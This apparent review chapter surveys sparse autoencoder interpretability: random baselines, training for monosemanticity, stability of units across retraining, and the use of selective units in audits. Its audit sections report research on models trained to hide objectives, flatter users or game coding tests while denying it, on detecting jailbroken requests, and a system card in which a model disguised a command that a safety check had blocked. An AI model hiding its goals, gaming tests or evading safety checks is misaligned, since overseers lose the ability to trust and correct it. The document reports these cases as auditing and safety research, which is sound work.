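If the usual scores show that an SAE has found a network's features, they should be much lower for a network with no features to find. As a control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with randomly initialized weights. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

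Even a random network's activations differ from word to word, so a latent that fires on one particular word can score well although the network has learned nothing. A high score is evidence that a latent follows some pattern in the text, but not that training created it or that the network uses it. Trained networks may still have more abstract latents that an average score doesn't distinguish from detectors of single words.

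Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random. They used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and compared full training with three restricted versions. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions throughout training. A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. A *frozen encoder* has fixed random input weights, so training can adjust each latent's threshold but not the pattern it responds to.

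The table shows two of their measures: explained variance for JumpReLU and a fact-editing test for BatchTopK. In that test, an algorithm learns which latents to swap between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language.

| Version | Explained variance | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
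| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90. In sparse probing with a single latent, the frozen-decoder and fully trained versions both scored 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. The researchers point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will align with almost any concept by chance.

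They say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. That is fair for sparse probing, but for the other results the claim depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas an arbitrary direction in this model's residual stream would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The encoder can also learn freely, and it determines when a latent fires, which is what automated interpretation measures.

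A frozen encoder is the stricter control for interpretability, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That share is still surprisingly high for latents with random input weights, which suggests that a single latent's score of 0.7 is weak evidence on its own.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They developed the soft-frozen version after noticing that directions stay close to their random starting points even in ordinary training. If so, the starting point partly determines what a latent represents, and two training runs from different starting points could produce different latents.

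### Training for monosemanticity itself

The losses so far reward accuracy and sparsity, and monosemantic latents are a hoped-for by-product. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, reward monosemanticity directly in SAEs for image models. They use an existing measure, MonoScore, which asks whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another:

MonoScore = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

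The sums cover all pairs of images n and m. The activations a are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s is the similarity of the two images according to a separate, fixed image encoder. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on each of two polar bear photos, whose similarity is 0.9, and an activation of 0.2 on a photo of food, whose similarity to each bear photo is 0.1. Its score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67. If the latent stops responding to the food, the score rises to 0.9. The measure therefore includes weak activations, which lists of top examples leave out.

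Computing MonoScore by comparing every pair of 50,000 images took almost 19 minutes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found an equivalent formula that needs only running totals and takes less than a second, which is fast enough to use in training. They add λ(1 − average MonoScore) to the usual loss, which makes each pass through the data take about 4% longer.

They tested four kinds of SAE on three image encoders. For BatchTopK on CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, the average score on new images rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while reconstruction accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They also measured *class purity*, which is the same as Zhang and colleagues' semantic consistency (the share of activating images that belong to the most common class). It rose in all 12 combinations, though by very different amounts:

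| SAE and encoder | Without MonoLoss | With MonoLoss |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, supervised encoder | 0.152 | 0.723 |
| BatchTopK, CLIP | 0.144 | 0.462 |
| BatchTopK, SigLIP2 | 0.233 | 0.326 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, CLIP | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Class purity is a useful check because the new loss doesn't use class labels. It is a less independent check for the supervised encoder, which learned from labels to place images of the same class close together. If the similarities also come from that encoder, rewarding similarity is nearly the same as rewarding purity. This may be why the gain is largest for that encoder.

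Any measure becomes less trustworthy when it is used as a training target, and there are signs of that here. The loss averages only over latents with a valid score in the current batch, so training can raise the average by silencing the worst latents instead of improving them. With SigLIP2 and the strongest setting tested, nearly 40% of latents fell to a score of zero. The rest looked cleaner, but they may have covered fewer concepts. Purity also tends to rise as a latent fires on fewer images, and a latent that fires on just one has a purity of 1.

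Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues had a similar result when they used the loss to fine-tune whole image classifiers. Applying the loss directly made the model overfit to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, so they added a layer and applied the loss there. In one comparison on a dataset of small photos, a unit from the ordinary network was active on 2,837 images of many kinds, while the unit of the same rank in the new network was active on 73, all of horses. The new unit is much more selective, but it misses most of the horses, since the dataset has ten equally common classes, each with far more than 73 images.

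The score also misses distinctions that the encoder used to measure similarity doesn't capture. If that encoder places wolves and huskies close together, a latent that responds to both will look monosemantic. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues suggest combining several encoders to make the score more reliable.

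## Whether selectivity survives retraining

A list of labeled units stays useful only while the units exist and keep their meanings. A new network trained from a different random start may have no units like the old ones. If the existing network is trained further, its units remain, but some may respond to different inputs. A new sparse autoencoder trained on an unchanged network may have different latents from the previous autoencoder.

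### How to match units

If we swap two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Unit 5 in one network therefore has no special relation to unit 5 in a network trained from a different initialization, so researchers have to pair units by similarity.

Researchers usually compare units from two networks by correlating their activations on the same inputs. Comparing weights directly would not work, because the networks may represent the same feature along different directions. Two autoencoders trained on the same network share its activation space, so researchers can compare their latents by the cosine similarity of their directions.

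Suppose that networks A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

*Best-match* pairing gives each unit in A its most similar unit in B, so A1 and A2 both get B1. *One-to-one* pairing gives every unit a different partner and maximizes the total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. The highest total here is 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.65 = 1.95, which pairs A2 with B2 instead of B1. A third rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match, which leaves A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. The number of units that count as recurring depends on the rule and on the minimum similarity researchers accept.

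| Rule | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| One-to-one | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Mutual best match | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The answer also depends on how similar units would be by chance, since the best match among many thousands of candidates will be somewhat similar to almost any unit. One baseline rotates B's layer at random, so that each new coordinate is an arbitrary mixture of B's units, and finds the best matches again. If these new matches had a correlation of 0.35 for all three units, the original best-match correlations would exceed the baseline by 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30. Only A1 would count as recurring if the required excess were 0.5. Chance matters less for cosine similarity in high-dimensional spaces, where even the best of several thousand random directions falls far short of the common threshold of 0.7.

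Polysemantic units can fail to match even when their features recur. Suppose a unit in network A responds to weekdays and chess notation, and a unit in network B responds to weekdays and recipes. If the three features are independent, equally rare and equally strong, the units' activations have a correlation of 0.5, because weekdays account for half of each unit's variance. The pair would not count as a match at a threshold of 0.7, although both networks represent weekdays.

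### Image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random starts. All four reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best match in another copy ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units had near-perfect counterparts and others did not. The average best-match correlation was lowest in the fourth layer.

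For many units, best-match and one-to-one pairing gave the same partner. When the two methods differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks use different numbers of units for the same group of features. If one network has six units for human faces and another has five, one-to-one pairing must give one of the six an almost unrelated partner. They conclude that networks share a core of features, and that groups of units often cover the same small space of patterns but divide it differently.

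*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* gives a more pessimistic result. It measured the total covariance between pairs of image networks under the best one-to-one pairing of their units, and widening the networks barely changed it. At every width but the smallest, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones. This may be because units with random weights mostly respond to a few simple properties of an image, such as its brightness, and training replaces these responses with more varied ones. The result still shows that a raw similarity score can be high without any learned features to match.

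The paper also reports that two networks' later units matched much better, though not perfectly, when the networks shared the same frozen early blocks and only the later layers trained from a new random start. Freezing two blocks was enough for a clear improvement. A developer who wanted an auditor's labels to remain valid after retraining could keep the previous version's early layers frozen, but those layers would not improve.

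### Language models from different starts

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring MLP units in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For each unit in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any unit in each of the other four, subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated layer, and averaged the four differences. They called the unit *universal* if this average was above 0.5.

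In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in the similarly sized Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is correct in principle, so the other units may still have something in common.

The universal units were usually easy to interpret. One activated when the previous token contained a comma, and another activated in medical texts. They tended to be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as one would expect of a unit that responds to a single rare feature. The activations of the other units mostly followed a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would. So in ordinary networks, selective units seem to be the most likely to reappear after retraining.

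*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) criticizes using this baseline to compare models of different sizes. A larger model has more rotated units, which raises the maximum that researchers subtract and can make its units look less universal. The number of units alone probably has a small effect. If the rotated units behaved like independent random draws, going from the small GPT-2's 36,864 units to the medium one's 98,304 would raise the expected maximum by only about 5%. The number of units also can't explain why Pythia-160M, which has as many as the small GPT-2, had a much lower share of universal units.

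Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, re-examined the five small copies and varied the threshold. After 300,000 training steps, 11.3% of units passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. The figure at 0.5 is higher than the earlier study's 4.2%, perhaps because they applied the threshold to each pair of copies separately, whereas the earlier study averaged over four copies first. They also used far less text, 5 million tokens.

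Ablating all the universal units reportedly changed GPT-2's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others had minimal effect. This would mean that about 94% of GPT-2's MLP units have little effect on its predictions. That is hard to believe, and it would be unwise to rely on the result until someone repeats the experiment with groups of equal size.

Larger models have more recurring units, but these make up a smaller share of the total. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from four families with up to 30 billion parameters, counting only pairs of units that were each other's best match. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many units has about ten times as many recurring ones, so their share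 is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Comparing model families is a harder test than changing the seed, because the families also differ in architecture and training data. But the test is more lenient in counting mutual best matches even when their correlation is low. Dravid and colleagues also found that the recurring units became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed less selective. They explain both trends with a model of limited capacity, like that of Scherlis and colleagues. In this model, features important enough to have their own units recur, while the rest share units in combinations that differ between networks. The number of less important features grows faster than the number of units with a single feature.

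### Further training and fine-tuning

When a developer continues to train a network, each unit keeps its position, so a researcher can compare the unit before and after the additional training without first matching units between the two versions.

Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. These figures don't cover the units that were never universal, which are the large majority.

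Fine-tuning usually involves much less training than the original run, and seems to disturb units less. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) assigned each MLP unit of Llama 3.1 8B the vocabulary token that best fitted the weights of its input signal, then did the same for the version trained to follow instructions. The token stayed the same for 75.4% of units, including one with the token "dog". When the researchers fixed that unit at a very high value in the instruction-following model and asked for its favorite animal, the model always chose dogs. The 75.4% figure could understate stability, because a change from "dog" to "dogs" would count as a new token, or overstate it, because a unit may keep its top token and acquire a second, unrelated meaning.

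In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked units by how much each contributes to its layer's output, and compared the rankings across successive checkpoints of three families of mixture-of-experts models. The median rank correlations between neighboring checkpoints were 0.84 to 0.94 during the original training and over 0.99 during later fine-tuning. The rankings of whole experts could look stable while the units inside them were still changing places. However, many small changes between neighboring checkpoints can add up to a large one. The rankings also don't measure what a unit responds to, so a unit could switch from chess to recipes and keep its rank.

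*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that masking the same three units in a family of Qwen models, or the same seven in a family of Llama models, ruined the predictions of both the original and fine-tuned versions.

By contrast, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that only 8% to 29% of the 200 most important units for a task were the same before and after instruction training. This can be reconciled with the earlier figures because, in a model with over 100,000 units, a small change in each unit's score can replace much of the top 200 while barely changing the overall ranking. Some of the turnover may not come from fine-tuning. When the study of models with experts picked the top 1% of units for a subject twice, using the same model but different texts on that subject, the two sets overlapped by only 51% to 68%.

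### A new autoencoder on the same network

Selectivity should survive most easily when only the autoencoder is retrained, since the network and its activations don't change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched the latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

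Autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Those with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Most latents had either a very close match or a poor one. The overlap fell as the autoencoders got wider, as it did with Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduces the share of latents without a match. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero.

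Latents that recurred more often had better automated interpretation scores on average, but some unmatched latents also scored well. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder might not have known that a latent for these citations was possible. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an autoencoder's latents as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

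Training autoencoders from the same random start can hide this problem. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose suspect the shared seed helps explain an earlier report that latents match well between neighboring layers.

### What the unstable latents represent

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called a latent *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and *unstable* if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable,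 and 38% were in between. Using one-to-one matching instead of best matches made almost no difference.

Unstable latents activated less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions were more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable latents' descriptions and 32% of the stable ones'. The researchers then switched off either some stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. Switching off the unstable latents made little difference to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage. However, these averages could hide the importance of latents that are rarely active.

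Unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. Suppose that one autoencoder has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along these directions:

- (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
- (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Both sets consist of three perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67, so no latents count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7, while all of them do at 0.65.

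Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea by finding the main dimensions covered by one autoencoder's unstable latents and measuring how well those dimensions captured another autoencoder's unstable latents. They captured the second set nearly as well as the first. But the shared space is large. By one measure, the unstable latents covered 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of any direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable.

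An artificial example shows that the proposed mechanism is possible. The researchers generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every initialization, while the latents for those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. This is no better than chance, since a random direction in a plane has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given direction in that plane about a quarter of the time. The example doesn't show that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

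When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had good automated interpretation scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability is therefore a useful check on whether an autoencoder has found something the network learned in training.

### What makes latents more stable

The type of autoencoder makes a considerable difference. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

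| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that an L1 penalty gave more overlap between runs than TopK, even at the same sparsity. However, L1 autoencoders reconstruct less accurately for a given number of active latents. JumpReLU partly avoids this trade-off, since it was as accurate as the least sparse TopK autoencoder in the table and more stable.

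A latent that reappears after retraining can still be wrong. If two units always fire together, an L1 penalty can favor directions that mix them, and it will favor the same mixtures from every random start. Agreement between runs therefore rules out an accident of initialization, but not an error common to every run.

Longer training reduces the unstable share up to a point. In the GPT-2 setting, it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Combining runs can also help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and used the most frequently recurring ones as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After brief training, it was almost as accurate as an ordinary one and had far more stable latents. This method requires training several autoencoders first.

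Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. In TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that recurred across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they studied most closely, the penalty also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of recurring latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, but they did not compare their method with an ordinary autoencoder of the smaller size.

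They also report that adding a latent's direction to the model's activations changed the text in the expected way 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures exclude latents for which the language model produced no valid description: 115 of the 300 sampled with the penalty and none of those sampled without it. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

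### Predicting stability from one run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three random starts for each setting. They counted a latent as stable if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in each of the other two runs. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at a time, 55.7% when 128 could, and 3.4% when 256 could.

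In the last setting, 69% of the latents were dead, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. Lowering the threshold to match the setting's chance level raised the share of matching latents only to between 13% and 15%. Stability likely collapsed in part because the activations being reconstructed have only 512 dimensions. With 256 active latents, many different sets of directions can reconstruct them well, and little in training makes two runs learn the same set.

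These results look very different from those of Jedryszek and Crook, who studied the same layer of the same model and found that under 2% of latents recurred without their penalty. Their definition was stricter because it also required the encoder weights to match, but even when only directions were compared, fewer than 10% of their latents had a close match. Their autoencoders had twice as many latents, which may explain some of the difference. Training length could matter too. Among the latents in Lim and colleagues' experiment that were clearly either stable or unstable, the stable share was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A stability figure for sparse autoencoders therefore means little without details of how they were trained.

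Training several autoencoders to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They used six statistics, including how often a latent is active and how similar its direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same autoencoder. Their prediction ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activity alone and 50% for guessing. The test left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, and these latents are presumably the hardest to predict.

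The best single predictor was crowding, which ranked 82% of pairs correctly. Latents with close neighbors recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Two checks suggest that this is not just because a crowded latent has more chances to match something nearby. When the researchers rotated the other autoencoder at random, crowding no longer predicted anything. A typical stable latent's activations also correlated at 0.90 with those of its match but hardly at all with those of the next most similar latent, so the matches seem genuine.

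A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, and then it ranked 77% of pairs correctly. All the runs processed the data in the same order, as in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Changing the order as well might make the latents less stable than these figures suggest.

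### A test for sparse designs

It is unclear whether competition between units, experts or sparse weights make the same units more likely to reappear when a network is retrained from a different random start. No published study appears to have matched units across random starts in such networks and compared the results with ordinary networks. The published Sparse Transformer models cannot be used for this comparison, because Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 with the same seed and data order.

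Existing evidence supports predictions in both directions. In ordinary networks, selective units recur more often than other units, so a design that produces more of them might also make more units recur. But very wide autoencoders are less stable than narrow ones, and sparse networks need very wide layers. A network with 8,192 units in each layer can divide up children's stories in many ways, so retraining may produce different units.

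A test at the scale of the Sparse Transformer would be affordable, since its models have only five layers. It could work as follows:

1. Train sparse and dense networks that reach the same loss, with at least five random starts for each design. Use a different data order for each start.
2. Record every unit's activations on the same held-out text, and match units one-to-one between every pair of networks with the same design. Report the results at several thresholds.
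3. Repeat the matching after shifting one network's text relative to the other's, and again with untrained networks, to measure how many matches arise by chance.
4. Write descriptions for the units of one network and score them on the matched units of another, using examples from the whole range of activations. Ablate both units to see whether they have the same effect.
5. Fine-tune each network on new text and compare every unit with its earlier self, using the same scores and ablations. Train a second copy for equally long on the original text, to separate the effect of the new text from that of further training.

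The random rotation that Gurnee and colleagues used would be a poor baseline here because it turns a sparse layer's rarely active units into mixtures that are active much more often and resemble the original units less. The excess correlation could then be higher for the sparse networks even if their units recurred no more reliably.

The networks' different widths also complicate the comparison. The dense model that matches the main Sparse Transformer's loss has 1,024 units in each layer, and the sparse one has 8,192. If half of the dense units recurred and a tenth of the sparse ones did, the sparse network would have more recurring units per layer, about 820 compared with 512. A fair report would give both the share and the number, along with how much of its performance each network keeps when only its recurring units are active.

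Models with experts need an extra step, because the experts also come in no fixed order. After retraining, a unit that responds to chess notation might reappear in an expert that receives different tokens. Its activation would be zero whenever the router didn't select that expert, which would lower the correlation even if the unit's weights had hardly changed. Researchers could compare the units on all tokens and then on only the tokens that reach both experts. If the correlation was low on all tokens but high on the shared ones, that would mean the unit had survived and the routing had changed.

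Part of the fifth step can be done without training new models. Korznikov and colleagues published snapshots of all 35 models at every tenth of training, so anyone could check whether the sparse units' meanings stabilize earlier than those of the dense units, and how many units change meaning later.

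## Relying on selective units in an audit

The word *audit* covers many kinds of inspection. The narrow kind that matters here checks a stated claim about a model by looking at its units. Suppose a company claims that its model ignores the user's gender when it gives career advice, and an auditor finds a unit labeled "the user is a woman". To use the unit as evidence, the auditor needs five things:

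1. A label that fits all of the unit's activations, including weak ones.
2. The rates at which the unit misses women and responds to other users, on texts like those the model will meet in use.
3. Knowledge of whether other parts of the network also carry the user's gender.
4. A causal check, such as changing the unit's activation to see whether the advice changes.
5. Evidence that all this still holds after the developer's next update.

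The third requirement is hardest to meet when the claim is that a model does not do something. A single unit that carries information about gender and changes the advice is enough to refute the company's claim. To confirm it, the auditor would have to rule out every other way gender could affect the advice.

### When the property is rare

Even a very good unit can be wrong most of the time it is active. Suppose that 1 text in 10,000 contains an instruction to conceal something, and that a unit is active on 90% of these texts and on 0.1% of all others. In a million texts, the numbers are:

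| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to conceal | 90 | 10 |
| No such instruction | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The unit is active on about 1,090 texts, and only 90 of them, or 8%, contain the instruction. For that share to reach half, the unit could be active on no more than about 1 in 11,000 of the texts without the instruction. Even an auditor who saw no false alarms would need to test about 33,000 such texts to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

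Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the auditor uses the flagged texts. Reading all of them is far less work than reading a million texts, and about one in 12 will contain an instruction. But a single activation is poor evidence that a particular text contains the instruction. Requiring a second unit with the same error rates to be active as well would raise the figure from 8% to 99% if the two units' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a spy novel could easily activate both.

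### Detecting a property that the auditor can name

An auditor who knows what to look for and has labeled examples can train a linear probe on all of a layer's activations instead of relying on a selective unit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared k-sparse probes on 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents with five standard baseline classifiers trained on the raw activations. They tested both on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, using the language model Gemma 2 9B.

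The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the baselines improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also made no meaningful difference when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When some of the training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

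An earlier study at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage when it used each latent's highest activation over the whole text instead of its activation on the last token. This change raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%. This experiment used a sample of 60 tasks, so the drop is about half a dozen tasks.

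Single latents also failed in ways that matter to an auditor. One latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", identified English texts containing such mentions with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. An auditor could have learned almost nothing about its performance on French from its error rates on English. Another latent picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but an auditor searching the labels for Italy would have missed it, because its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

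Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test in 2025 that was closer to a safety audit. They tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised to get past the model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with disguises absent from the training set. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

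The probe on all the activations was nearly perfect on the new examples, with an AUC above 0.999. The researchers had expected a probe with only a few latents to do better there, because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. No single latent was enough to fit even the training data, and a probe on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap between the two probes.

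One reason is that the SAE discarded some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a second probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its score was only 0.0018 lower on examples like those in training, but 0.048 lower on the new examples. If these scores are AUCs, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Testing only on familiar data would have made this loss of information look harmless.

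The probe's near-perfect AUC of 0.999 doesn't solve the problem of rare properties, though. It could have that AUC even if 0.1% of harmless requests scored higher than every harmful one. In that case, if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, at most 9% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

### Finding a behavior that nobody has named

Often the auditor has no claim to check and must first work out what might be wrong. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an experiment in which four teams investigated a model that its developers had deliberately given a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The teams also had tools other than SAEs, and one of these tools, searching text by meaning, worked well too. Their success is therefore weak evidence that SAEs were necessary.

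Sheshadri and colleagues compared such tools systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the target, and each experiment gave it one more tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the behavior. It ran 16 investigations for each combination of target and tool.

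With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. On the easiest group, the five tools that read or changed activations averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger form of training against confession, these tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

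SAEs did help in one case. The investigator found a model's skepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. If SAEs made no difference, a gain this large would occur by chance in less than 1% of comparisons, but it could have occurred in any of 56 models. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools. With each of three other tools, the investigator found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations.

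In another case, the right latents were active and accurately labeled, but the labels did not lead the investigator to the right questions. The target wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem, and the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) gave the auditor a narrower task. The paper trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from a conversation. Descriptions of active SAE latents generally helped. The same kind of information from the model before it learned the secret mostly didn't help, so the useful signal came from the secret itself. Writing the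 start of the model's answer and letting it continue worked better than using the descriptions, with success rates above 90% for two of the three kinds of secret.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the latents did less well because a model can refuse to answer a question without using the secret. In the career-advice example, the auditor should therefore look at the gender unit while the model gives advice. If the unit is inactive when someone asks the model whether it knows the user's gender, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know.

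None of these experiments measures how well units help check a stated claim about the cause of a behavior. A test design from Anthropic comes closer. A language model reads a conversation and a claim that a specific change to the prompt would alter the target model's behavior, then judges whether the claim is true, with or without a tool such as an SAE. The researchers know the answer because they made the change and measured the result.

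### Use before release

Developers publish *system cards*, which describe the tests they ran on a model. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with using SAE latents to investigate the model's behavior. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, reports that earlier versions of that model occasionally tried to get around restrictions, for example by disguising a command that a safety check had blocked. Latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. The card concludes from this that the model was aware its actions were deceptive, even where its written reasoning left this unclear.

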